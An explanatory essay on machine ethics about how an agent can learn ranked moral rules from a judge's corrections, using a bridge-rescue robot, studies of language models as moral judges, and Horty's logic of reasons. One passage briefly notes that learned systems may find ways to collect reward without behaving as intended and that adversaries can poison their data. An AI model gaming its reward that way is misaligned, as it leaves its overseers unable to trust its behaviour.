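# Learning moral principles from the feedback of a moral judge

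## How an agent can learn morals from a judge

Machine ethics is the field of research that tries to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. Designers can either write moral principles into a machine before it starts work or build it to learn them from being corrected when it acts wrongly. The corrections come from a moral judge, which can be a person, a panel, a program or another AI model that assesses what the machine did. The machine, whether robot or software, is called an agent because it perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal.

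Learning from a judge runs in a loop:

1. The agent meets a situation in which some facts matter morally.
2. It acts.
3. The judge assesses the act and sends a response.
4. The agent changes what it holds to be right, or how it tends to act.
5. The change carries over to new situations.

Without the fifth step the judge would have to stand beside the agent for ever, and would in effect be doing the agent's job.

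### The bridge world

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example that contains most of the difficulties that arise in the loop. A grid map has land in the north and south, water between them, and one narrow bridge. A delivery robot starts somewhere on the northern shore and has to take a package to a spot on the southern shore as fast as it can. Each turn, it can move one square north, south, east or west, stay still, or pull a person out of a neighbouring water square. People wander about the map, and sometimes one falls off the bridge. If the robot enters an occupied bridge square, it knocks the person there into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the robot pulls them out.

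If nobody is on the bridge or in the water, the robot can make its delivery. If a person is drowning, it should stop delivering and rescue them, and if a person is crossing the bridge in front of it, it should wait. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) had left open whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid when that delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should get to choose the setting. Baum and colleagues treat it as beyond dispute that the robot should help a stranger who is drowning.

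In the hard case, one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the robot's way, so the robot cannot both wait and rescue. Baum and colleagues require only that good reasons support whatever the robot does. They don't settle whether waiting or rescuing is morally right, although they give priority to the rescue in their worked example. If the person on the bridge is out of the robot's way, there is no conflict, and the robot should rescue the drowning person and avoid the other.

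A *case* is one such situation together with the act, for example one person on the bridge, one drowning, and the robot standing idle. The judge's *verdict* might be that standing idle was impermissible, or that going to the rescue would have been better. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an act and that other facts can outweigh. The robot has a reason to go to the rescue because somebody is drowning, and a reason to hold back because somebody is standing in the way, which remains a reason even when it is outweighed.

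Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain the difference between a reason and a verdict with a stock example from philosophy. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you can save a drowning child. Overall you ought to save the child. But the promise still counts, which explains why you feel you owe your friend an apology afterwards.

A *principle* is a general statement that also covers cases nobody has judged yet, such as "rescuing a drowning person matters more than not knocking someone off a bridge". The *feedback signal* is what the judge gives the robot. It could be a bare "wrong", a score of −1, a comparison of two acts, or a correction with its reason, such as "you should have rescued that person, because they were drowning". Baum and colleagues use corrections with reasons because they think people find it natural to criticise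 one another this way. The reason also narrows down what the robot can learn from the correction. If the robot is told only that standing idle was "wrong", it could equally well learn that drowning people need help or that packages should not arrive late.

### States, acts, rewards and labels

The robot learns its delivery job by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. At each moment the world is in some *state*. The robot chooses an *act*, the world moves to a new state with a certain probability, and the robot receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* maps states to acts, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

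In Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, which develops the bridge world further, the robot's delivery task gives +1 for reaching its destination and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of, for example, 0.99. One could try to include morality in the same reward, and Dargasz gives an intuitively plausible version: −1 whenever a person is pushed into the water, +1 when all persons are rescued, and 0 otherwise.

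In the hard case, suppose the robot knocks the person off the bridge and has everyone out of the water ten steps later. With those figures, the moral part of its reward is −1 + 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.10. If it waits and lets the other person drown, the moral part is 0. Waiting therefore scores slightly higher on the moral part alone, but only because of the discount factor; without discounting, the two options would tie. A designer who picked 0.99 for technical reasons would have unintentionally made a life-and-death choice. This illustrates Dargasz's general complaint that moral rewards contain an implicit answer to every moral conflict, and nobody directly controls what that answer is.

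Knoks and Slavkovik raise a more philosophical worry. There are usually several reasons, of different kinds, for and against the same act, but a single reward can represent only one respect in which an act is good or bad. They think using several separate reward signals partly solves this problem, though ranking the signals in a fixed order creates other problems.

Baum and colleagues keep the moral facts separate from the rewards and record them as *labels* on each state. The bridge world has two labels, B (a person is on the bridge) and D (a person is drowning). The full state has to record where the robot is and, in Dargasz's more detailed version, where each person is and how long each can stay afloat, so there are a great many states. The two labels allow only four combinations, so a lesson that the robot attaches to labels applies to many states at once. But somebody has to list the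 labels beforehand, and a fact missing from the list can never become a reason for this robot, however good the judge is.

### Why designers bring in a judge

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit gave the field its standard division of methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, the categories listed in the subtitle of their paper *Artificial morality* (2005). *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, by Wallach, Franklin and Allen, defines each one. A top-down approach starts from an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, and works out what a computer would need to follow it. A bottom-up approach may use a theory to specify the task, but it does not build the theory into the machine's controls. Instead, the machine learns, or develops through a process modelled on evolution or child development. A hybrid approach keeps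 the flexibility of learning and checks the resulting choices against explicit principles.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that top-down design lets people predict what a machine will do and scrutinise how it decided. These are serious advantages, but the rules don't cover every situation. Allen and colleagues describe a rule-bound robot as having a "bounded morality", inoffensive as long as it meets only situations its designers predicted. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) describe how such a robot can fail. "Harm" means different things in different settings, so a general ban on it is hard to write down. People also have preferences they can't put into words, so the rules leave these out. And rules that look fine individually can conflict. In an Isaac Asimov story, a robot stands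 motionless because any move risks breaking one of its laws, and later experiments with "ethical" robots have produced real deadlocks. If a designer gives the delivery robot on the bridge the rules "never knock anyone into the water" and "rescue anyone who is drowning", it has no way to choose between them when it can't follow both. Ranking the rules would break the deadlock, but people disagree about how to rank them.

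Learning from examples avoids much of this. One can train a system on dilemmas labelled "permissible" or "impermissible", or have people rank a language model's outputs and train the model on the rankings. Either way, the system will pick up preferences that nobody has managed to formalise. Tennant and colleagues note that such systems need a lot of experience, that they may find ways to collect reward without behaving as intended, and that an adversary can poison their data.

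The drawback that bears most directly on morals is that the reasons for a decision stay hidden. If a robot of this kind is asked why it went past the drowning person, its only true answer is that doing so maximised its reward. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this doesn't justify the decision. Although they note that we readily accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves us a vegan lunch, we are less willing to accept it from a machine.

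Tennant and colleagues placed existing methods on a line from fully hand-written to fully learned. They found most of them near the two ends and argued for the middle. Learning from a judge can fall at several points on that line. The design of Baum and colleagues is a hybrid. The designers fix in advance the labels, the kinds of act that matter (waiting, rescuing) and the form of any rule, but the list of rules starts empty and the judge's corrections fill it. If the judge gives only scores and the system stores only numbers, the method is much closer to the fully learned end, and most of the worries about hidden grounds return.

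Using a judge also does not resolve the hard questions of ethics. Tennant and colleagues leave open whose values an agent should learn, and when the agent learns from a judge, this becomes a question of who should judge. Allen and colleagues also note that moral upbringing is not very reliable even with human children, which is a problem for any developmental approach to machine morality.

### What the feedback changes

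In the fourth step, some part of the agent has to change, and which part changes greatly affects what people can check afterwards.

The agent can learn an explicit rule. Suppose a delivery robot has never learned that drowning people matter, and it passes one while carrying a package. The judge tells the robot that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot then adds "if someone is drowning, rescue them" to its list of rules. This is a *default rule*, which a higher-ranked rule can override. Anyone can read the list, see which correction added the rule, and delete it. The robot decides how to act by using logic to work out which rules apply and which of them take priority.

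A moral principle can be written as a sentence in ordinary language, such as "saving a life comes before sparing someone a fall". People might write such principles themselves, or a program might infer them from a set of judged cases, as GenEth does. AI developers use lists of written principles, known as constitutions, to judge and train language models. A written principle can express far more than a rule built from two labels, but some procedure or model, the *executor*, has to decide what it implies for the case at hand. Two executors may read the same principle differently.

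Or it can be a disposition in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what the network outputs. When the robot gets −1 for standing idle, training shifts the weights a little, which makes standing idle less likely. The weights contain no sentence or rule that someone could inspect.

Tennant and colleagues describe two common learning methods, which differ in how a correction carries over from one state to another. The simpler method keeps a table with an estimated value for every act in every state. A correction made when the robot stood at the foot of the bridge does not directly change the values for the state one square further east. The other method replaces the table with a network, which can also estimate values for states it has never encountered. The correction then spreads to whatever states the network treats as similar, and nobody has chosen how far it spreads.

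Real systems mix these approaches. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares outputs against written principles, and its preferences then serve as the reward used to adjust the weights of the model being trained. Tennant and colleagues observe that anyone can read the principles, but the learned link between them and the model's behaviour is very hard to interpret. Someone who changes the principles still has to test whether the behaviour changed as intended.

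Dargasz instead uses explicit rules to determine which obligations the robot has, and trained components to make the robot meet them. A neural network learns how to carry out a rescue, and a filter blocks moves that would push someone off the bridge. The judge's corrections apply only to the rules. Baum and colleagues had published the design without testing it, but Dargasz built a prototype. In its first experiments, the robot learned its reasons from case-by-case feedback. The judge in those experiments was a rule-based program, so we can learn little from them about how well the feedback loop works with human judges, who may contradict themselves.

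### Correcting an output and revising a principle

An operator who sees the robot idling while somebody drowns can take over the controls and send it across the bridge. This may save the person, but it corrects only one output, and the robot will idle again the next time somebody is drowning. To prevent that, the correction has to change something that the robot will use again.

Dargasz separates two faults that such a correction can repair. The robot may be missing a reason altogether, like the one that rolled past with its package, or it may recognise both reasons but rank them wrongly or not at all. Baum and colleagues work through an example with no ranking. The robot has the rules "if B, wait" and "if D, rescue", so in the hard case it picks one at random, and this time it waits. The judge gives the same feedback as before, that the robot should have rescued the person because they were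 drowning. Since the robot already has that rule, it adds a ranking instead, with rescue above waiting.

Baum and colleagues distinguish two ways an act can be justified. It is *internally* justified if the agent's reasons support it overall, and *externally* justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. The robot that ignored the drowning person was internally justified, since nothing in its list counted against delivering the package. Each good correction narrows the gap between internal and external justification.

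A revised principle applies to more situations than the one that prompted the revision. Dargasz defines *moral robustness* as the property that an agent's conduct changes in morally significant ways only when the circumstances do. A robot that reasons from labels has an advantage here, because moving the package, the destination or the starting square doesn't change the labels B and D.

A revision is also riskier than a single correction because it applies beyond the case that prompted it. The judge saw one person on the bridge and one in the water, but the resulting ranking applies whenever B and D conflict. B holds equally when five people are on the bridge, or when the one person there would not survive the fall. Dargasz acknowledges that intuitions about the hard case shift with details such as how likely the collision is and whether a rescue might still succeed after a short wait. Knoks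 and Slavkovik object to any fixed order because, they report, philosophers generally accept that the relative importance of two moral factors can reverse from one situation to another.

A judge who watches the robot plough through five people to reach one swimmer will want to revise either the principle or the first verdict, and it may not be obvious which. The judge may keep the verdict on the first case and narrow the principle, so that rescue comes first only when one person stands in the way. Or the judge may decide that the first verdict was a mistake and the robot was right to wait. Philosophers call this search for a fit between judgements about cases and general principles *reflective equilibrium*, and *Computational ethics* (2022) puts a computational version of it at the centre of a framework for AI.

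## Choosing the judge and what it reports

When a verdict clashes with a principle, the judge decides which one to change. An agent that learns this way is unlikely to end up with better morals than its judge, so its designers have to choose the judge carefully. They also have to choose what feedback the judge gives, which can be anything from a bare "wrong" to a full explanation.

### Who could do the judging

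Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, suggest several candidates for the judge: a user, a human overseer, a committee of experts, a set of norms from public deliberation, or some mixture. Their running example is an AI therapist that has learned to protect its patients' private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The therapist counts the patient's location as private, so it does nothing. The judge objects that it should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The therapist then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks that rule above privacy.

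The patient could also be the judge. In a later version of the example, the patient asks the therapist not to intervene, and would presumably have complained about the report that the other judge demanded. Affected users know things about their own case that nobody else knows, they are present whenever the agent acts, and they have a strong claim to be heard because they live with the results. But they would be judging a case they are party to. And many of the people an agent affects are not its users, like the person on the bridge, who never ordered a package.

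A panel of ethicists has no such stake, but it is expensive, can look at only a few cases, and its competence is hard to establish. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) collected answers to twelve moral scenarios from lay people and from philosophers employed at universities, then asked 586 members of the public to compare answers in pairs. The raters did not find the philosophers significantly better in any of five respects, which included spotting the morally relevant facts, weighing them and reaching a clear conclusion. Two features of the study weaken this evidence against expertise. The raters were lay people too, so the method would miss any skill that lay people can't recognise. The researchers also entered only the best answer from each group for each scenario, and they had more lay answers to choose from. Still, the study gives no reason to expect that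 the public would rate a panel of philosophers above lay people.

Asking the public to judge is appealing if they have to live with the agent. In practice, researchers tend to ask whoever is easy to recruit. Delphi, a model trained to predict moral judgements, learned from 1.75 million of them, and according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most came from educated crowd workers in the United States. Nobody can collect that many judgements each time a robot does something doubtful, so the public usually has to judge in advance, on cases that somebody else thought up. People will also often disagree, so the designers need a way to combine their answers.

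A hand-written program, which Baum and colleagues proposed for their first tests, avoids all these problems. The program works out from the labels what the robot was obliged to do, and checks whether the robot's last move could have been the first step in doing it. If it could, the program returns nothing; otherwise it returns the neglected obligation and the reason for it. It costs almost nothing per case and covers every situation that the labels can describe. But anyone who can write this program already has the rules that the robot is supposed to learn, and could have installed them directly. Such a program is therefore useful for testing whether a learning method works, but not for finding out what is right.

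The remaining option is a language model, which can judge any situation that someone can put into words, thousands of times a day, for very little money. But any legitimacy it has as a judge comes from the people whose judgements it reproduces, so its legitimacy depends a good deal on how well it reproduces them.

### How closely language models match people

On straightforward verdicts, recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people and several models judge each of 500 short items selected from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of the items, and the human annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favors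 the models, because matching a majority is easier than matching one other person. The annotators also came from a pool of only five people with a broadly Central European background.

The figures look similar in a more practical setting. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) used a model to look for ethical breaches in mental-health support that chatbots gave in a Chinese context. On a sample of 100 conversations, the model agreed 87 percent of the time with the verdicts two experts reached after discussing their differences. Before that discussion, the experts had agreed with each other on 92 percent.

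Language models match human moral judgments much less closely when people disagree with each other. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma they collected as many verdicts from language models as there were human votes, and compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable. The two shares were close when nearly all the humans agreed. When the humans were evenly split, even a pool of several models, which did better than any single model, was off by about 30 percentage points on average. The models often gave the same answer repeatedly, usually "acceptable". An agent that learned from such a judge would pick up a firm rule in cases where people have no firm rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes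 the same tendency in the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare. The models' preferences there are almost absolute, while people's are a matter of degree.

A model can judge a case only as it is described, and whoever describes it has already partly decided which facts matter. Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with lay people on two sets of scenarios. On scenarios from published research, no model did worse than lay people on any of the five questions, and several did better. The researchers then wrote new scenarios without morally loaded wording and with irrelevant details. On these, raters found three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek) worse than lay people at picking out the facts that mattered. One explanation is that the published scenarios were in the models' training data. Another, which matters more for an agent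 acting in the world, is that textbook dilemmas already leave out irrelevant details.

Rewording a dilemma can change a model's verdict even when the facts stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and had another model rewrite them. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were asked again with no edits. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 percent. In one dilemma, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

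The verdicts were even less consistent when the researchers changed how they asked the question. They asked for the verdict before or after the explanation, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt. Across these formats, the verdicts agreed only 67.6 percent of the time. The four models all date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones, but four models built for longer reasoning weren't much more consistent.

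People are sensitive to wording too, though apparently less so. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers model judges in general and includes tests on factual questions. In it, rewording the prompt cut agreement from 0.89 to 0.24 for model judges and by around 0.1 for human judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

If two findings hold up, more capable models will be harder to sway as moral judges but no more representative of people's moral views. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotional framing reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no moral verdicts, and that more capable models shifted less. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of people on a questionnaire about basic moral concerns, and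 found that the gap grew as the models became more capable.

### Whether the judge's word is enough

People seem willing to take moral advice from a machine. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice as comparable to that of professional ethicists, or better. Philosophers who study moral testimony disagree about whether anyone should take a moral claim on trust. Hardly anyone objects if you believe a stranger about the time of the next train, but something seems amiss if you believe that eating meat is wrong because a stranger told you so, and you have no idea why it might be.

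*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys explanations of what might be wrong with relying on moral testimony. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Even if testimony can transmit it, perhaps we should still try to gain moral understanding, which involves grasping why an act is wrong. Relying on others might also damage one's character.

The worry about character hardly applies to a delivery robot. If there were no moral knowledge, a robot that agreed with its judge would only be conforming, but so would the judge's other pupils. The point about understanding has practical consequences whatever one thinks of machine minds. A robot that has only memorised verdicts can be right about cases like those it has seen and still have nothing to guide it in others. If it has also learned that the drowning was what mattered, it can use that when it finds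 a person drowning in a canal.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that mainly asks for deference from cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. A correction that comes with its reason resembles cooperative testimony, but the robot of Baum and colleagues still defers to the judge about both the reason and the verdict. It adds "if someone is drowning, rescue them" to its list simply because the judge said so, and it cannot check whether drowning matters. It does gain a premise that it can combine with others.

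Defenders of moral deference reply that relying on a better judge lowers the risk of doing wrong. This seems to me the stronger consideration for a machine that acts on other people, since the swimmer mainly wants to be pulled out. But deferring lowers the risk only if we can tell who the better judges are. We can check a moral judge only against other judges or our own considered views, not against observed outcomes as we can with a weather forecaster.

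For the same reason, high agreement with people doesn't prove that a model is morally competent. Kilov and colleagues compare such a model with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would reproduce the common mistake of thinking that division always makes numbers smaller.

Internal justification depends on the reasons an agent has, and external justification depends on the reasons there are. An agent that learns perfectly from a judge ends up with the judge's reasons. If the judge believes that punctual delivery outweighs a stranger's life, a robot that passes a drowning swimmer to deliver on time is justified internally but not externally, and learning faithfully from that judge cannot fix this.

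Baum and colleagues can reply that they ask only for justifiable acts. Jahn and colleagues likewise hold that an approach based on reasons needs no single "ethical ground truth". This position has considerable merit, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that somebody's drowning is a reason to rescue them, even if they disagree about why. A judge can therefore correct a robot that fails to attempt the rescue without first settling which moral theory is right.

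The reply still depends on moral truth. By justifiable acts Baum and colleagues mean externally justified ones, and their promise of a justified agent assumes that the feedback teaches it valid reasons. So the judge doesn't need a complete theory but must still be right about many particulars. The judge in their example also demands more than their standard requires. If good reasons support both waiting and rescuing in the hard case, a judge who reproaches the robot for waiting is enforcing one defensible ranking over another.

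### What the judge can send back

Suppose the robot waited at the bridge while someone drowned. The judge could respond in any of these ways:

| Signal | Example | What it reveals | What it asks of the judge | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "That was wrong." | Whether the act was permissible | One yes-or-no decision | What would have been right, and why |
| Score | "−3 out of 5" | How bad the act was | A scale that stays the same from case to case | Which facts produced the number |
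| Comparison | "Rescuing was better than waiting." | The order of two acts | Thinking through two acts | Whether either was permissible |
| Correction | "You should have rescued them." | An act that would have been right | Knowing what the agent could have done | Which fact called for that act |
| Correction with reason | "You should have rescued them, because they were drowning." | A fact to look out for next time | Working out one's own grounds and stating them | Grounds the judge leaves out or is unaware of |

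When the judge gives verdicts, it matters how the agent interprets silence. In Baum and colleagues' design, the judge responds only after a wrong act, so the agent treats silence as approval. This is safe if the judge is a program that checks every act, but a human judge may be silent because they missed a wrong act.

Scores carry more information than verdicts if the judge uses the scale consistently, which model judges have trouble doing. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 25 model judges assessed the same items under two instructions that differed only in wording. The change in wording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and judgments were least stable on the task that used an ordered scale.

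A judge who compares two acts needs no scale, and the scale can be worked out afterwards. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a number, here *a* for option A and *b* for option B, and assumes that

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal numbers give a probability of one half. A gap of 0.4 gives about 60 percent, which Kilov and colleagues used as a benchmark when planning how many comparisons to collect. If A is 0.4 above B and B is 0.4 above C, the model predicts that judges will prefer A to C about 69 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. In the experiment with new scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below lay people at spotting the facts that mattered, so the formula gives a probability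 of about 41 percent that a rater would prefer its answer to the lay one.

The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between the options' numbers. Adding 10 to every number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no zero point separates permissible acts from impermissible ones. A robot trained only on comparisons may learn that idling is better than pushing someone off a bridge without learning that both are wrong.

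The model also can't distinguish one judge who wavers from a group that is firmly divided, since either can produce a 60–40 split. It also converts a judge's certainty into a gap between the options, whether or not that certainty is justified. If 60 percent of people prefer to rescue, the gap is 0.4, but if a language model picks the rescue 99 times out of 100, the gap is 4.6. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly finds that when model judges have to pick a winner, their choices can suggest a bigger difference in quality than their separate scores support.

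To give a correction, the judge has to know what else the agent could have done, which isn't always easy from outside. Jahn and colleagues concede that the judge rarely sees the full situation and may not see what the agent sees. In their format, the judge names a kind of act, such as reporting a risk of self-harm, and the agent has to work out which phone call would count as reporting it. The judge therefore needs somewhat less technical knowledge, but the agent may carry out a sound correction badly.

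### How much a stated reason is worth

A small example shows why it helps for the judge to give reasons. A delivery robot plays a loud chime at two in the morning on a private road, and the judge says "wrong". Three features could explain the verdict: the chime was loud, it was night, and the road was private. Assume that the act was wrong because of one of these features, or because of two or three that were all needed together. There are then 2³ − 1 = 7 possible explanations: each feature alone, each pair, and all three. The verdict fits all seven, so the robot has learned almost nothing about why the act was wrong.

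Three more verdicts settle the matter if each one concerns the same act with one feature removed:

- A quiet chime at night in the private road: permissible. The loudness was needed.
- A loud chime at noon in the private road: permissible. The hour was needed.
- A loud chime at night in a public street: still wrong. The private road had nothing to do with it.

The ground was therefore the loud noise at night. With *n* suspicious features there are 2ⁿ − 1 candidates, and *n* further verdicts are always enough. Ten features give 1,023 candidates and need ten more verdicts. In the example, no choice of questions could guarantee success with two verdicts, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four candidates.

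If the judge had instead said "because it was loud and people were asleep", the robot would have needed only one exchange. It would also have learned that people were asleep, a fact nobody had put on the list.

Verdicts also have a weakness, since they settle which features matter only if the features combine as assumed. Suppose a robot breaks a promise and injures somebody, and either would have been wrong on its own. Removing just one of them leaves the act wrong, so a learner that tested each feature by removing it would conclude that neither mattered. A judge can prevent this mistake by giving both reasons and saying that each is enough to make the act wrong.

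But a stated reason can replace three verdicts only if it is sincere and complete. If the judge had said only "because it was night", the robot in the private road would have kept quiet all night, even where a soft chime would have bothered nobody. It would have done worse if the judge really resented robots in private roads and mentioned the noise because that sounded more respectable.

### Do people's reasons match their choices?

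For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. They first asked which facts about a patient ought to count. Then they presented three pairs of patients who differed in things like years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents, and asked participants to choose between the patients in each pair and explain their choices. Finally, they described five ways of deciding, from gut feeling to adding up weighted factors, and asked how well each matched what the participants had done.

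Four of the twenty participants changed their minds about which facts mattered. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant was irrelevant, but then used it in a decision as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", the participant noted. Two others revised their view of dependents when the interviewers asked for their reasons. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information might change their choice.

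Many participants felt that weighing the factors described their thinking best. They could tell the interviewers which factor mattered more, but not by how much. Their general accounts of how they decided weren't enough to reconstruct their reasoning, partly because some participants switched from describing what they had done to describing what they would recommend as a policy. The reasons they gave while deciding were more informative. This favours a judge who explains each correction while making it over one who writes down a general method beforehand.

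Even those reasons had unstated conditions. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Others counted dependents only if they were young. Several thought time on the waiting list became important only at around five years, when patients on dialysis face a growing risk of death. "Because she has children" is a sincere reason, but an agent that took it as complete would give a patient with four children more priority than some of these judges intended. It would make a similar mistake if it gave each factor a fixed weight and added them up, since one participant gave the waiting list more weight when the other differences between the patients were small.

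Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. They also can't show whether the reasons people gave were their actual reasons, because people made their choices and explained them in the same conversation. The interviews are stronger evidence that the stated reasons were incomplete than that they were insincere.

Machidon and colleagues provide some data on completeness. They let annotators tick any of ten grounds for calling an act wrong in everyday moral questions, including harm, dishonesty and broken promises. They measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of grounds both ticked divided by the number either ticked. If one ticks harm and dishonesty and the other harm and disrespect, the overlap is one third. The overlap between people averaged 0.42, and it was 0.27 on items about duties and excuses. Since an act can easily be harmful, dishonest and a breach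 of trust at once, the most likely explanation is that each annotator named some of the grounds and left out others.

The overlap between people and language models was lower still, at 0.35 and 0.24, and some of the differences would matter to a learner. One item is about whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver's excuse is "No because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model classed it as morally wrong. An agent that learned from the models' reason would learn about car theft rather than about relevance. The top models also agreed with each other about grounds far more than people did, with an overlap of 0.69 on the everyday questions, so a panel of models could look nearly unanimous about reasons that people don't share. Machidon and colleagues add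 that a model's stated reasons aren't evidence of what produced its verdict.

Asking for a reason can also change the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had models explain themselves before judging, 22.8 percent of the verdicts on unedited dilemmas changed, and more of them spread the blame or blamed nobody. The kidney interviews suggest that being asked for a reason affects people too. The change may be an improvement if reflection brings up something the judge had overlooked, but the designer should expect some verdicts to differ when the judge gives reasons.

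A judge's stated reasons are often incomplete, but they are still useful as guesses that the agent can test. If the judge says "because it was night", the agent can ask about a soft chime at night in a public street, where night is the only suspicious feature left. If the judge finds that permissible, the stated reason was incomplete. One extra verdict is enough to reveal such an omission, as long as the missing feature is on the agent's list. Hidden thresholds take more work, because the agent has to vary the number of children or the years of waiting until the answer changes. These checks are worth doing for developers who build written principles from annotators' reasons, since any condition an annotator forgot to mention will otherwise be missing from the principle too.

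## Updating ranked rules after a correction

When the judge gives a reason for a correction, the agent has most of a new rule. It must still rank that rule against its existing ones, based on only one remark about one case. Baum and colleagues give a procedure for this that is short enough to carry out by hand.

### Horty's logic of reasons

The procedure is based on a logic that the philosopher John Horty set out in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). The logic uses a set W of facts, a set R of default rules, and a ranking of those rules. Each rule has the form X → Y, where X is a reason and Y is what that reason calls for. The ranking may be incomplete, so it may not rank every rule against every other.

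A *scenario* is any selection of rules from R, including the empty selection. It amounts to a proposal about which rules the agent should follow right now. To test a scenario S, assume the facts in W, and assume that the agent does everything the rules in S call for. A rule X → Y is then

- *triggered* if these assumptions imply X;
- *conflicted* if these assumptions rule out Y;
- *defeated* if some triggered rule ranks above it and calls for something that, given the facts, rules out Y.

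A rule is *binding* in S if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. S is a *proper scenario* if the rules that bind in S are exactly the rules S contains. An agent that follows a proper scenario has no grounds for adding or dropping a rule.

### From rules to permitted moves

In the bridge example, most of W comes from the labels B (a person is on the bridge) and D (a person is drowning). The robot also has to know which obligations clash, and that depends on where everyone is. Baum and colleagues treat an obligation such as "rescue" as the set of all move sequences that would fulfil it, and compare the first moves in each set. In the hard case, a rescue has to start with a move south, while waiting allows every move except south. The two obligations share no first move, so the robot adds "not both wait and rescue" to W. If the person on the bridge is out of the way, the obligations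 share a first move, so the robot adds nothing and can follow both rules.

The robot then works out the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random. Baum and colleagues hold that a random choice is enough in a tie, because the robot is obliged only to satisfy one consistent set of demands or another. The *shield* allows only moves that could begin to fulfil every obligation in the chosen scenario, and the robot's trained delivery policy chooses among them. The method assumes that someone has supplied the list of first moves for every obligation in every state. Baum and colleagues leave it to later work to have the robot learn those lists.

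The judge is a *partial function*, which means that it gives no output for some inputs, in this case the permissible acts:

judge(state, labels, act) = (obligation, reason), or nothing.

The obligation is one that the robot violated, and the reason is the label that grounds it, for example (rescue, D). The robot responds in two steps:

1. It adds the rule "reason → obligation" to R, unless the rule is already there.
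2. It ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it was following.

Dargasz adds a third step, which adds any rankings that the existing ones imply. If rule *a* outranks *b* and *b* outranks *c*, then *a* outranks *c*.

### The bridge, line by line

Suppose a robot starts with no rules and has four encounters.

| Encounter | Facts | Rules followed | Act | Judge returns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
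| 1 | D | none | keeps delivering | (rescue, D) | adds D → rescue |
| 2 | B | none | walks into the person | (wait, B) | adds B → wait |
| 3 | B, D, cannot do both | B → wait, by chance | stands still | (rescue, D) | ranks D → rescue above B → wait |
| 4 | B, D, cannot do both | D → rescue | goes south | nothing | none |

In the first encounter there are no rules, so the only scenario is the empty one, which is proper, and the shield allows every move. The correction adds a rule but no ranking, because the robot was not following any rule that the new one could outrank. The same happens in the second encounter, because nobody is drowning and so the rescue rule is not triggered.

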